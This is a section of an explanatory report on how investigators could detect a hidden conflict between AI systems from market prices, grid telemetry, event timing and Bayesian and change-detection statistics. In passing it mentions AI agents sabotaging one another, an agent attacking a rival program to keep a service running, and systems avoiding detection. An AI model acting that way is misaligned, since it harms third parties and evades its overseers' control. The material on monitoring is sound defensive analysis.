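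The bids clearly show two bots, each trying to displace the other. Yet only two of the 85 bids reached the public ledger, one from each bot. Someone reading the ledger later would see one successful transaction and one failed one, with no sign of a bidding war. Daian and colleagues had to write their own software and run six monitoring computers around the world to record the other bids before they disappeared. Over nine months they collected more than 708 million observations.

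Daian and colleagues grouped bids into auctions mainly by timing, so they may have combined unrelated activity. They checked some cases by hand and excluded bots with fewer than four bids in an auction from their overall statistics. The bots' behaviour was still hard to interpret. All-out competition should have driven fees up until almost no profit remained, but on average the winners of contested auctions kept most of the revenue. The researchers suspect that the bots were cooperating without an agreement, at the expense of the people who process transactions and collect the fees. Since 2021, much of this bidding has moved to private auctions, so outsiders now see less of it.

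### Trades made before an attack

Someone who knows that an attack is coming might bet on its effects, so suspicious trades could give a warning before any damage occurs. The best-known test of this idea is "Trading on Terror?", in which the law professors Robert Jackson Jr. and Joshua Mitts argued that some traders knew in advance about the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

Their main evidence was a surge in short selling (a way to profit when a price falls) of shares in a New York fund that holds Israeli stocks. In September, traders sold short an average of 1,581 of the fund's shares a day, or 17% of its trading volume, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?*. On 2 October, five days before the October 7th attack, they sold short 227,820, according to The Business Standard's *Did someone make millions in trade with advance knowledge*.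 This was 144 times the September average and 99% of that day's volume.

The paper also discussed trades in Tel Aviv, but it overstated their potential profit a hundredfold. Israeli share prices are in agorot, each worth a hundredth of a shekel, and the paper treated them as shekels. The correct figure was 32 million shekels (about $8.6 million), according to Ynetnews' *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7*. The exchange also told L'Orient Today that the suspicious position in one bank's shares had been taken by another Israeli bank with strict compliance checks.

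Jackson and Mitts corrected the error but stood by their finding about the New York fund, which the Israeli regulator's inquiry had not covered. Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023) reports a better objection to that finding. On the same day, 2 October, short sales made up more than 90% of trading in funds for several other countries, including Canada, Norway and Egypt. Investors often rearrange their holdings at the end of a quarter, and this was the first trading day of a new one.

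This comparison explains the high percentage but not necessarily the number of shares. The figures imply that total trading in the fund was about 25 times its September average, so a single large customer may have been responsible. That customer could even have been buying, because a dealer who sells shares it doesn't yet hold also records a short sale. Only the account records could show who was betting on a fall.

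Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide more recent and stronger evidence. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new accounts on the site Polymarket that made about $1.2 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% probability. Earlier that month, prosecutors in Israel had charged a military reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets based on classified information (Michigan Public, 2026).

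Mitts and Ofir also searched two years of Polymarket data and flagged more than 210,000 suspicious bets. Nearly 70% of these won, with an estimated profit of $143 million, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. More than 60,000 of the suspicious bets lost. Investigators can use the trading data to decide where to look, but they would need other evidence, such as messages or access records, to prove that a particular trader had inside knowledge.

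The method is less promising for a hidden conflict between AI systems. In the Israeli case, people allegedly knew a secret and used it to make money. If no person knows about a conflict, only the AI systems involved could trade on it, and a system trying to stay hidden has good reason not to. A large bet on a rival company's failure is more likely to come from an employee who knew about an ordinary problem or a criminal who planned to cause one. Even a bet from an AI system would be evidence of one planned attack and wouldn't show that the other side was fighting back.

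### How the price of computing is measured

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour. A rental-price index, such as Silicon Data's index for Nvidia's H100 chip, combines prices from many providers into one figure. The index can move even when no provider changes its price. Suppose three providers charge $2, $3 and $4 an hour, so the average is $3. If the cheapest provider sells out and leaves the index, the average rises to $3.50, an increase of nearly 17%.

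Cloud companies also sell idle capacity at a lower spot price, on the condition that they can take the machines back at short notice, which at AWS is two minutes. AWS once let spot prices jump as customers bid against one another, but since late 2017 it has adjusted them gradually to follow longer-term supply and demand. If a conflict occupied thousands of machines for two hours, the AWS spot price might barely change. A sudden increase in the number of customers losing their machines would be a faster signal, but AWS doesn't publish this minute by minute.

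Neither kind of price covers the whole market. The largest AI developers own their chips or rent them for years under private contracts, so they could use far more of their existing capacity without affecting any published price.

### Recent price moves and their ordinary causes

Computing prices moved sharply in both directions in 2025 and early 2026. In June 2025, AWS cut the price of some machines with Nvidia chips by up to 45% as chips became easier to get. In January 2026, it raised the price of certain machines that customers reserve in advance for AI work by about 15%, citing expected supply and demand.

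Memory prices moved much further. Reuters reported that Samsung had raised the price of a 32-gigabyte memory module by 60%, from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November. In February 2026, the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90 to 95% in a single quarter. AI data centres were buying huge amounts of memory, and manufacturers had shifted production towards the specialised kind that AI chips use, leaving less for everything else.

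These increases show how large a price move can be without sabotage. An analyst who treated a 50% rise in memory prices as an indicator of conflict would have raised a false alarm during an ordinary shortage. Conformity among AI agents could make such shortages more abrupt. Anthropic expects resources to run out suddenly if many agents make similar decisions about how to use them. Thousands of agents might all rent the same cheap type of chip on the same morning, much as the agents in the job-queue experiment flooded the queue.

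### What a price spike would have to show

An analyst could adapt the event-study method by comparing the affected price with similar ones. If the rental price of a chip rose 12% in one region and 10% everywhere else, only about 2 percentage points would need a local explanation. Conflict would be a more plausible explanation if prices rose only for the types of chip and in the regions that two rival systems used, and no product launch, local power cut or large new customer could account for the rise.

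The rise would also have to be large enough to see, and causing one that large would be expensive. Suppose customers worldwide rent a million chips of one type at $2.50 an hour, no more are available, and a 10% price rise would make other customers give up 10% of their chips. To push the price up to $2.75, the two AI systems would have to rent 100,000 chips between them, at a cost of $6.6 million a day. Someone would be billed for this, and if the systems were using stolen accounts, the account owners would probably notice well before anyone studying a price index did.

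Billing records are therefore more promising than prices. Bollinger and colleagues suggest also using billing anomalies and unusual purchases of computing power to detect AI systems outside human control. As with inference traffic, a provider could look for two customers whose use rose in turn, but it would have to rule out competitors trying to serve the same surge of users. The provider would also need to know what the machines were doing, since a company preparing for a busy season and an AI system preparing for an attack might place the same order.

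A successful attack could make computing cheaper. If one system destroyed its rival's project, the rival's owner might stop renting thousands of chips, and the price would fall. An analyst who watched only for price spikes would miss the attack. One who also watched for falls would have to distinguish it from other causes, such as a cancelled product or a new data centre.

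## Testing whether an anomaly is a failure, an attack or a two-sided fight

Anyone who calls an outage, a power swing or a price jump a hidden conflict between AI systems is making four separate claims. Investigators can test them as four questions, in this order:

1. Was it deliberate, meaning that someone or something acted in order to affect the other system?
2. Were there two sides, each acting against the other?
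3. Did software act without human direction?
4. Were both sides AI systems?

If the answer to any of these questions is "no", the event is not a hidden conflict between AI systems and the investigators can stop. Asking the questions in this order saves effort because telemetry sometimes shows whether an event was deliberate and two-sided, while answering the others usually requires private records.

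The October 2025 AWS outage would fail the test, since neither Amazon program acted because of the other. The hackerbot-claw attack was deliberate but one-sided. If two governments ordered their AI systems to attack each other, the fight would have two sides, but people would be directing it. Mirai and Hajime competed for devices without anyone directing each takeover, but neither was an AI system. Of the cases described so far, only Anthropic's fighting agents clearly meet all four conditions.

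If investigators are 80% sure that the answer to each of the four questions is yes, given that the earlier answers are yes, they should be only 41% sure of a conflict between AI systems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

### Was it deliberate?

To show that an event was deliberate, investigators need a trace of a hostile action, such as a falsified sensor reading, and a link from that action to the damage. The usual mistake is to assume that something suspicious found near a failure caused it.

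Power engineers have worked for years on telling failures from attacks, because an attacker who falsifies sensor readings can make a healthy grid look as if it has a short circuit. Electrical measurements alone may not show whether a short circuit is real, so some researchers combine them with network traffic and computer logs.

*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reading at the sensor, in the network message that carries it and in the control program that uses it. In the paper's example of a fault, all three records hold the same abnormal value. In an example of a data attack, the sensor recorded about 1.16 million, but the message and the program had about 1.43 million, so someone had probably changed the value on the way. In a third example, the readings arrived intact and a number then changed inside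 the program, which points to an attack on the program's memory.

The method is easy to explain to an operator, but it can fail when two events happen at once. In the last example, an attacker alters the message reporting a real fault. The analyst sees the mismatch and wrongly blames the attacker for the whole failure. The researchers wrote the event sequences themselves, so they have no accuracy figure.

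Other researchers train classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new events into types. They often report a score called macro-F1. For each type of event, F1 combines the share of the classifier's alarms that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and macro-F1 is the average over all types. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores about 0.5 with two types and 0.2 with five.

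*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence for combining electrical measurements with network data. The researchers divided recordings of normal operation and five kinds of attack into half-second windows. Their classifier scored 0.77 with electrical measurements alone, 0.85 with network data alone and 0.96 with both. But they had shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, so a test window often had a close neighbour in the training set. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, the score with both kinds of data fell to 0.88 on average and to 0.80 in one strict test.

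Even those figures may be too high. Each kind of attack came from a separate recording, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the recording session rather than the attack. Hoque and colleagues advise treating the scores as an upper bound.

A widely used laboratory dataset from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows how much the choice of test can matter. It has 78,377 samples from a small test grid with two generators, and 71% of them are attacks. In *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning*, Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026) separated attacks from natural events with about 93.7% accuracy. Removing the computer logs did not hurt performance, so they concluded that electrical measurements were enough.

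That conclusion depends on splitting the samples at random. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, Islam and Shihavuddin (2026) found that nearly 46% of the test samples in such a split had a near-copy in the training set. Their best classifier scored 0.905 on randomly chosen samples but only 0.594 when they held back whole files for testing. In the second test, it labelled most natural events as attacks. In *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) also held back whole files, and asked classifiers to choose among five types of event. No method scored above 0.45, with or without the logs. This may be partly because the data attacks in this set were designed to imitate real faults.

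Rashid and colleagues got much better results on data from a digital test substation at TU Delft in the Netherlands, even with whole recordings held back from training. A classifier that used only network traffic scored 0.87, and one that added other sources only when its confidence was low scored 0.93. Network traffic was the most useful single source in both this study and Hoque and colleagues' study.

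In *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) used only electrical measurements. They simulated 17 kinds of fault and attack for half a second each, took 4,800 samples a second and again split the samples at random. Several of their twelve classifiers exceeded 99.8% accuracy. On a new six-second simulation, the best neural network still did well, but a random forest was confident enough to answer only 49% of the time.

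| Study | Data | Score after shuffling | Score on a stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | 1,529 half-second windows, six types | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test |
| Alihodžić and colleagues | 78,377 samples from a laboratory grid, two types | 0.92 | None reported |
| Islam and Shihavuddin | The same laboratory grid, two types | 0.905 | 0.594 |
| Rashid and colleagues | The same laboratory grid, five types | None reported | 0.44 |
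| Rashid and colleagues | 5,838 one-second windows from a test substation, six types | None reported | 0.93 |
| Abukhousa and colleagues | 22 seconds of a simulated grid, 18 types | 99.9% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy, but some classifiers seldom answered |

Accuracy is also likely to be lower on a real grid because grids change and simulations leave out some of the irregularities of real measurements. Abukhousa and colleagues note that a classifier typically needs retraining whenever the grid's layout or operating conditions change. *RealPDEBench* (2026), which tested models of physical systems other than power grids, found that training on real rather than simulated data reduced errors on real measurements by 9% to 79%.

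Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in the laboratory data. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of natural events. If 71% of events are attacks, about 96% of its alarms will be right. If attacks cause 8% of events, as in the European telecoms reports for 2024, only about 44% will be right.

A classifier can miss attacks that leave little trace in the data it sees. Hoque and colleagues tested one on network traffic from real and virtual substations, where it could see the messages' headers but not their contents. It caught 87 to 98% of attacks that changed which messages the devices sent, but only 11 to 35% of those that changed the values inside ordinary-looking messages.

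A classifier trained on known attacks would be even less reliable at identifying a conflict between AI systems, since nobody has labelled examples of such a conflict on a power grid. An alarm could justify collecting the logs but not making a public accusation, because it would show only that the event resembled some attack in the training data.

### Two false alarms

In November 2011, a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. The control system's logs showed a login from a Russian internet address, and the state's terrorism intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken in and destroyed the pump. The login was five months old and used the username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the system. The utility had asked him to look at some data while he was on a family holiday in Russia. A phone call to him would probably have prevented the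 alarm. Later that month, federal investigators said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

On the morning of 8 July 2015, United Airlines grounded its flights for more than an hour. At 11:32, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for over three and a half hours. The *Wall Street Journal*'s website also failed around midday. The evening before, someone using an account linked to the hacker group Anonymous had wondered publicly whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street.

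United blamed a faulty router, and the exchange traced its trouble to a software update. The newspaper's website may have been overloaded by readers looking for news about the exchange. Many people suspected a coordinated attack, but Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said the same day that the failures at United and the exchange did not appear to be malicious.

Intelligence analysts try to avoid such mistakes by listing the competing explanations and asking how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. This table does so for both cases:

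| Evidence | Ordinary failures | One-way attack | Two-sided fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011: login from a Russian address | Fits, if someone with access was travelling | Fits | Fits |
| 2011: the login used the contractor's name | Expected | Possible with a stolen password | Possible with a stolen password |
| 2011: the pump failed five months later | Expected, since the events need no connection | Unlikely, unless the attacker waited | Very unlikely without other exchanges in between |
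| 2015: three organisations had failures on one day | Unusual but possible | Expected in a coordinated attack | Possible, but they weren't rivals |
| 2015: a hostile post the evening before | Possible, since such posts are common | Fits an attacker who boasts | Little bearing either way |
| 2015: the exchange's trouble followed an update | Expected | Unlikely, unless someone tampered with the update | Unlikely for the same reason |
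| 2015: nothing suggested that one organisation's systems had acted on another's | Expected | Fits an outside attacker | Very unlikely |

The Russian login attracted the most attention in 2011, but it barely helps distinguish between the explanations because it fits all of them. The five-month gap helps much more. With so many large organisations, some will have failures on the same day by chance, although the coincidence in 2015 made an attack seem likely. The sequence of events inside each organisation was better evidence.

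Neither investigation had to consider a two-sided fight seriously. If it had, evidence of a break-in would not have been enough.

### Were there two sides?

To identify a two-sided fight, investigators need evidence that each side's actions made the other's more likely. The usual mistake is to conclude that two systems are responding to each other just because their actions alternate.

A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, describes events that make further events more likely for a while. *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) describes how criminologists have used it to study retaliation between gangs. For two parties, A and B, a simple version is:

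rate of A's actions = μ + Σ a·e^(−δu) + Σ b·e^(−δv)

Here μ is the background rate, the rate at which A would act without any influence from earlier actions. The first sum adds a boost of size a for each earlier action by A, where u is the time since that action. The second adds a boost of size b for each earlier action by B, where v is the time since that action. The boosts fade at a speed set by δ. B has an equation of the same form with its own values.

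If A and B are fighting, b should be above zero in both equations. If only A is attacking and B's systems are reacting to the damage, B's equation will show a boost from A's actions, but A's equation will show little or no boost from B's. With boosts of this shape, b/δ in A's equation is the average number of extra actions by A that one action by B directly triggers. *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data* (2026) recommends this interpretation.

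For an example, take the values that *Modelling sparsity, heterogeneity, reciprocity and community structure in temporal interaction data* (2018) uses to illustrate the model: μ = 0.25, b = 1 and δ = 2 for both parties, with no boost from a party's own actions. If time is in minutes, each party acts about once every four minutes when left alone, and each action triggers half a reply on average. Suppose a log shows four deletions:

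| Time in minutes | Who acted | That party's rate just before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.25 + e^(−1) ≈ 0.62 |
| 1 | A | 0.25 + e^(−1) ≈ 0.62 |
| 1.5 | B | 0.25 + e^(−1) + e^(−3) ≈ 0.67 |

The last rate includes two boosts because A had acted twice, half a minute and a minute and a half before.

An investigator can compare the fight model with the explanation that A and B are acting independently at their background rates of 0.25. The last three actions were 2.47, 2.47 and 2.67 times as probable under the fight model, which gives a combined ratio of about 16. But the fight model also predicts two more actions over the whole period than independent action would (half a reply to each of four actions), so the time without actions multiplies the ratio by e^(−2), or about 0.135. If nothing more happens for a few minutes, the likelihood ratio is about 2.2, which is weak evidence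 for a fight.

If A and B kept alternating every half minute for ten more actions, the ratio would rise to about 300, and chance would be a poor explanation. But the calculation compares a fight only with chance, and ordinary software can produce the same sequence for other reasons.

### What can imitate a fight

Automatic retries can produce exactly the times in the table. Suppose program A sends a request, filter B blocks it half a minute later, and A tries again half a minute after that. The model will show a boost in each direction, and these boosts are real, because each program's action causes the other's. But A is only retrying a request, and B is only enforcing a limit.

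A common cause can produce the same log without any contact between A and B. Suppose both depend on a supplier whose service fails at 0 minutes and again at 1 minute. Each time, A's repair program acts at once and B's acts half a minute later. The log again shows A at 0, B at 0.5, A at 1 and B at 1.5. Jin and Huang (2025), in *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, warn that an unobserved stream of events can create false links between observed streams. They prove that analysts can sometimes detect the unobserved stream if it affects enough of the observed ones. Investigators should therefore include data from bystanders, such as the supplier's other customers. If the bystanders' programs act at the same moments, a common cause is much more likely than a fight.

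Busy periods can also create false links, because both parties act more often during working hours. Analysts can reduce this problem by letting the background rate vary with the time of day, as *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) describes.

Mossel and Sridhar (2026), in *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes*, offer a way to find links without estimating the background rates. The simplest approach is to compare how often B acts just after A with how often A acts just after B. If only A influences B, the first count should be higher. But in an evenly matched fight, both counts rise by the same amount, so their difference is zero and the test would miss the pattern investigators are looking for.

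Mossel and Sridhar solve this by also counting groups of three actions, two by A and one by B. They add the counts for the orders A, A, B and B, A, A, then subtract twice the count for A, B, A. They prove that the counts of pairs and triples together reveal whether a link exists, even when background rates change over time.

The method can establish that at least one party influences the other, but not that the influence runs both ways, so it can't distinguish a fight from a one-way attack. Its proof also assumes that background rates change gradually and that each action has its strongest effect immediately. A faulty update that disturbs one service immediately and another half a minute later would violate these assumptions.

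The results also depend on the form of the model. *Flexible multivariate spatio-temporal Hawkes process models of terrorism* (2022) studied attacks by two armed groups, Boko Haram and Fulani extremists. In one version that described the interaction between the groups poorly, the estimated influence of one group on the other fell almost to zero. Even an accurate estimate would not show that the groups were attacking each other, because the model uses the times and places of attacks but not their targets. Investigators of a suspected AI conflict would likewise need to know what each action damaged.

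### Conflicting controllers in mobile networks

Engineers already look for conflict among AI programs that run mobile phone networks. One program might raise a transmitter's power to give customers faster connections while another lowers it to save electricity. The operator knows which settings each program controls, because the programs must request access to them, but may not know how every setting affects the network's performance.

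In *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN*, Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues (2026) detect conflicts from data in three stages. First, two small neural networks estimate how strongly each setting is related to each performance measure. The second stage combines the strong relationships with a known list of which program controls which settings to map the programs, settings and performance measures. The third stage searches this map for conflicts, such as two programs that control different settings affecting the same measure, or that interfere through a longer chain of effects.

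In tests on 10,000 artificial samples covering four AI programs, seven settings and four performance measures, the system found every conflict without a false alarm. With a new method for choosing the strong relationships, it typically needed 15 rounds of training to find the simpler conflicts perfectly and two rounds to find those involving longer chains.

These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers generated the data from a known model and gave the neural networks the correct relationships during training. An operator investigating a real network wouldn't know those relationships, and they might change from day to day.

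The programs in this study have incompatible goals and share equipment, but they aren't hostile, so most of what the system finds would be accidental interference. The method would still be useful to a cloud operator, who knows which customer controls which machines and could look for pairs of customers whose changes harm each other's performance. The operator would then have to find out whether either customer's software was causing the harm on purpose.

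### Changing one condition

Investigators can learn more by intervening than by watching. In an intervention test, they change one condition and see whether the suspicious behavior adapts. An operator who suspects that B is trying to stop A's web server could rename the server and move it to another machine. A clean-up script that deletes files with the old name would no longer find it. If B searched for the server and stopped it again, that would be strong evidence that B was targeting it.

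The operator can also pause one program at random times and watch the other. For example, the operator might divide 80 minutes into eight equal periods and pause A during four of them, chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four periods out of eight, so if pausing A has no effect on B, the probability that B is least active in exactly those four periods is 1 in 70. The operator would then repeat the test, pausing B and watching A.

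Random timing makes a common cause unlikely, because a supplier's failures won't follow the operator's random choices. But it doesn't rule out retries, since pausing a program that keeps sending requests would also reduce the activity of the filter that blocks them. The operator would still need to look at what each program did, or change the server's name as in the first test.

Ordinary cloud software adapts too, which is the main difficulty with intervention tests. Autoscaling adds machines when demand rises, and failover moves work to a backup when a machine stops. If an operator shut down half of A's machines, autoscaling might replace them within minutes, just as an agent defending itself might.

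To test whether A is reacting to B or only autoscaling, the operator could disconnect B and create the same load or failure artificially. Autoscaling should respond as it did before, because it reacts to the load regardless of who caused it. If A took a further step only when B was responsible, such as disabling B's account, autoscaling could not explain that. The operator can also read the autoscaling rules beforehand and write down the response they should produce.

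These tests require control over at least one of the systems, so outside observers can't carry them out. Observers can sometimes use a change that wasn't made as a test, such as when AWS engineers switched off automatic removals during the October 2025 outage. An operator may be reluctant to pause a service that customers depend on, and would probably have to test a copy or wait for a quiet period.

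### Did software act without human direction?

Investigators need to determine whether a person chose to act against the other side, which requires the instructions each system received and a record of which steps people approved. Identifying a human owner isn't enough, because someone starts almost every program. The agents in Anthropic's sabotage experiment chose to attack one another, whereas people picked the targets in GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

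Speed does not prove that a system is acting independently, although people often treat it as proof. A person can write a script that sends a thousand commands a second, or give an agent a list of targets and leave it running overnight. Activity that continues all night shows that software is doing the work, but not who decided on it. A system's description of itself, such as hackerbot-claw's claim to be autonomous, doesn't prove independence either.

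Gaps in the activity say a little more about whether people are directing an attack. If the attack changes direction only during one country's office hours, people are probably making the main decisions. If it changes direction within seconds at any hour, people probably aren't approving each step, though someone may still have ordered the attack.

In many cases, human instructions will be only partly responsible for an attack. A company might tell its agent to keep a service running "whatever happens", and the agent might then attack a rival program. Nobody ordered the attack, but the instruction made it more likely. Investigators should record the exact instruction, not just whether someone ordered the attack, because the instruction is what the company could most easily correct.

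### Were both sides AI systems?

Investigators have to determine separately for each side whether an AI system is acting. They would look for a model's written reasoning, or for requests to an inference provider just before each action. The usual mistake is to identify an AI system on one side and assume that its opponent is one too.

When hackerbot-claw attacked Datadog, ordinary access rules protected the main code, although the company also used AI models to review submissions. If the access rules had automatically blocked the intruder's account after each attempt, the logs would have shown a rapid exchange between an AI system and fixed rules.

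Investigators could test for AI by watching how each side handles an unfamiliar obstacle. A simple script will usually repeat the same command or stop. An AI agent may read the error message and write a new command that fits the situation. A skilled person can also do this, but seldom within a few seconds and many times in a row. The test is less reliable when an agent has written a script in advance, as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did. That script will behave like any other fixed program, so investigators would need to find out what wrote it.

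A name in a log isn't enough to show who was responsible, since attackers can plant evidence that implicates someone else. Billing records and a provider's own logs are harder to falsify, though they can still be misleading if someone used stolen keys. If one side runs a model on its own computers, investigators may have to examine those computers.

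## Combining weak signals and counting false alarms

Most of the signs described so far are weak evidence on their own. Three of them together could be strong evidence of a hidden conflict, but a single power cut could also cause all three. Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly a combination of signs points to a conflict and how many false alarms to expect from it.

### What one sign is worth

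Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states the rule in terms of odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds compare two explanations before anyone looks at the evidence, so they depend on the base rates. The posterior odds compare the same explanations afterwards.

In an invented example, a hidden conflict between AI systems causes one of the 1,000 notable outages in a year, so the prior odds of conflict are 1 to 999. A test flags 90% of the outages caused by conflict and 5% of the ordinary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18. When the test flags an outage, the odds that a conflict caused it rise to 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%.

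Counting outages gives the same answer. Each year the test flags about 50 ordinary outages and, on average, 0.9 real cases. So more than 98% of its flags are false, even though it classifies about 95% of outages correctly.

Making the test more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught every conflict, the probability would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting the share of ordinary outages it flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise the probability to about 15%.

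Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same problem in software that watches computers for intruders. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught all 20 records could flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms at best would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then.

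*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, but that a detector everyone ignores is useless. The obvious alternative is to wait for more signs before acting.

### What three signs are worth

If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three signs as strong as the first give 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832, so the odds become 5,832 to 999 and the probability of conflict rises to about 85%. But only about 73% of real conflicts would show all three signs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so waiting for all three would miss about 27% of them.

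The signs are independent if, among ordinary outages, an outage that shows one sign is no more likely than any other to show the second or third, and the same holds among outages caused by a conflict. These signs are often not independent. For example, a power cut can reduce a company's traffic, make its health checks fail and push up the price of renting chips in the region. If an ordinary fault always produces all three signs or none, the second and third signs add no evidence, so the likelihood ratio stays at 18 and the probability stays under 2%.

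Even a little dependence between the signs makes their combination much weaker evidence of conflict. If the three signs were independent, they would appear together in an ordinary outage only about once in eight years, and the probability of conflict when all three appeared would be 85%. If one power cut a year also sets off all three, that probability falls to about 39%, because the power cut produces more false alarms than chance does. With ten such power cuts a year, it falls to about 7%.

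Analysts can check whether two signs are independent by going through a year of ordinary outages. If each sign appears in 5% of outages and they are independent, they should appear together in two or three outages out of 1,000. If they appear together in twenty, they probably share a cause. Analysts could then treat the pair as one sign or leave out the outages that the shared cause explains.

### How much depends on the base rate

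Nobody knows how often hidden conflicts cause outages, so the figure of one a year is a placeholder. The table uses the same test and 1,000 outages a year, and varies only how many of those outages hidden conflicts cause.

| Assumed frequency of conflict | Probability after one sign | Probability after three independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| Once a century | 0.02% | 6% |
| Once a decade | 0.2% | 37% |
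| Once a year | 1.8% | 85% |
| Ten times a year | 15% | 98% |

Two analysts could agree about every piece of evidence and still put the probability at 6% and 98%, because they started from different base rates. An analyst who publishes only the final probability hides this difference. It would be more useful to publish the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to whatever base rate they find plausible.

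### How often unrelated failures coincide

Several failures on one day can look like a sign in their own right. Suppose an observer follows 200 services that fail independently, each on one day in 200. On an average day one of them is down, but the number varies:

| Services down on the same day | Expected days a year |
|---|---|
| None | 134 |
| One | 135 |
| Two | 67 |
| Three or more | 29 |

Even without a common cause, the observer would see three or more failures on the same day more than twice a month, and five or more about once a year. This is one reason the failures at United Airlines, the New York Stock Exchange and the *Wall Street Journal* on one day in 2015 were poor evidence of an attack.

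The odds are very different if the observer names the services in advance. Three particular services would all fail on the same day about once in 22,000 years (one day in 200 × 200 × 200). If the observer names a group of ten competing AI services, at least three of them would fail on the same day about once in 190 years. Either event would be remarkable if the services failed independently. But if all ten rent machines from the same cloud company, and it has an outage one day a year, they will fail together every year.

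An observer should fix the time window in advance, along with the list of services. Looking for failures on the same day, then in the same week and then in the same hour gives the observer three chances to find a coincidence.

### Detecting a lasting change

Outages are separate events, but much telemetry is a continuous series of readings, such as the number of failed logins each day. A conflict might raise these readings slightly for weeks without any single one standing out.

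The simplest detector raises an alarm when one reading crosses a fixed limit. It is slow to detect small changes because it uses only the latest reading. If the readings follow a bell curve and the limit allows one false alarm per 1,000 days, it will take about 210 days to detect a rise of half a standard deviation in the average.

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page introduced a better method, CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes how it works. For each new reading, the detector divides the reading's probability if the change has happened by its probability if it hasn't, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence. When the total crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

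This is Bayes' rule in another form, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. For a bell curve whose average rises by d standard deviations, the amount to add for a reading x is:

d × (x − d/2)

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the baseline. The following example looks for a rise of half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5:

| Day | Reading (x) | Amount added | Running total |
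|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.425 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.425 | 1.325 |

None of these readings is unusual by itself. A threshold of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms. The total is still far below 6.9 on day 5, but a few more weeks of slightly high readings would probably push it above the threshold.

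A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a graph. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings after it occurred, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at reading 112.

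### Lorden's limit on the delay

In 1971, the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out how fast any such detector can be. No detector can have the shortest delay for every possible time of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged detectors by their average delay in the worst case. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly:

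delay = ln(γ) / I

Here γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and I is the average information each reading provides after the change, measured as the log-likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the result to errors by language models, explains that a detector has to collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it stops to keep false alarms that rare, and each reading supplies I units on average. CUSUM comes close to this limit.

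For a bell curve whose average rises by d standard deviations, I is d²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, ln(γ) is about 6.9. A rise of half a standard deviation gives I = 0.125 and a delay of about 55 days, while a rise of one gives I = 0.5 and a delay of about 14 days.

| Rise in the average | One false alarm per 1,000 days | Per 10,000 days | Per 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 221 days | 295 days | 368 days |
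| Half a standard deviation | 55 days | 74 days | 92 days |
| One standard deviation | 14 days | 18 days | 23 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a third to the delay in the first step, but halving the size of the change quadruples the delay. Finding a cleaner measurement therefore usually helps more than tolerating more false alarms. For example, a server operator who counts only the logins that fail just after a permission change would have less background noise than one who counts all failed logins.

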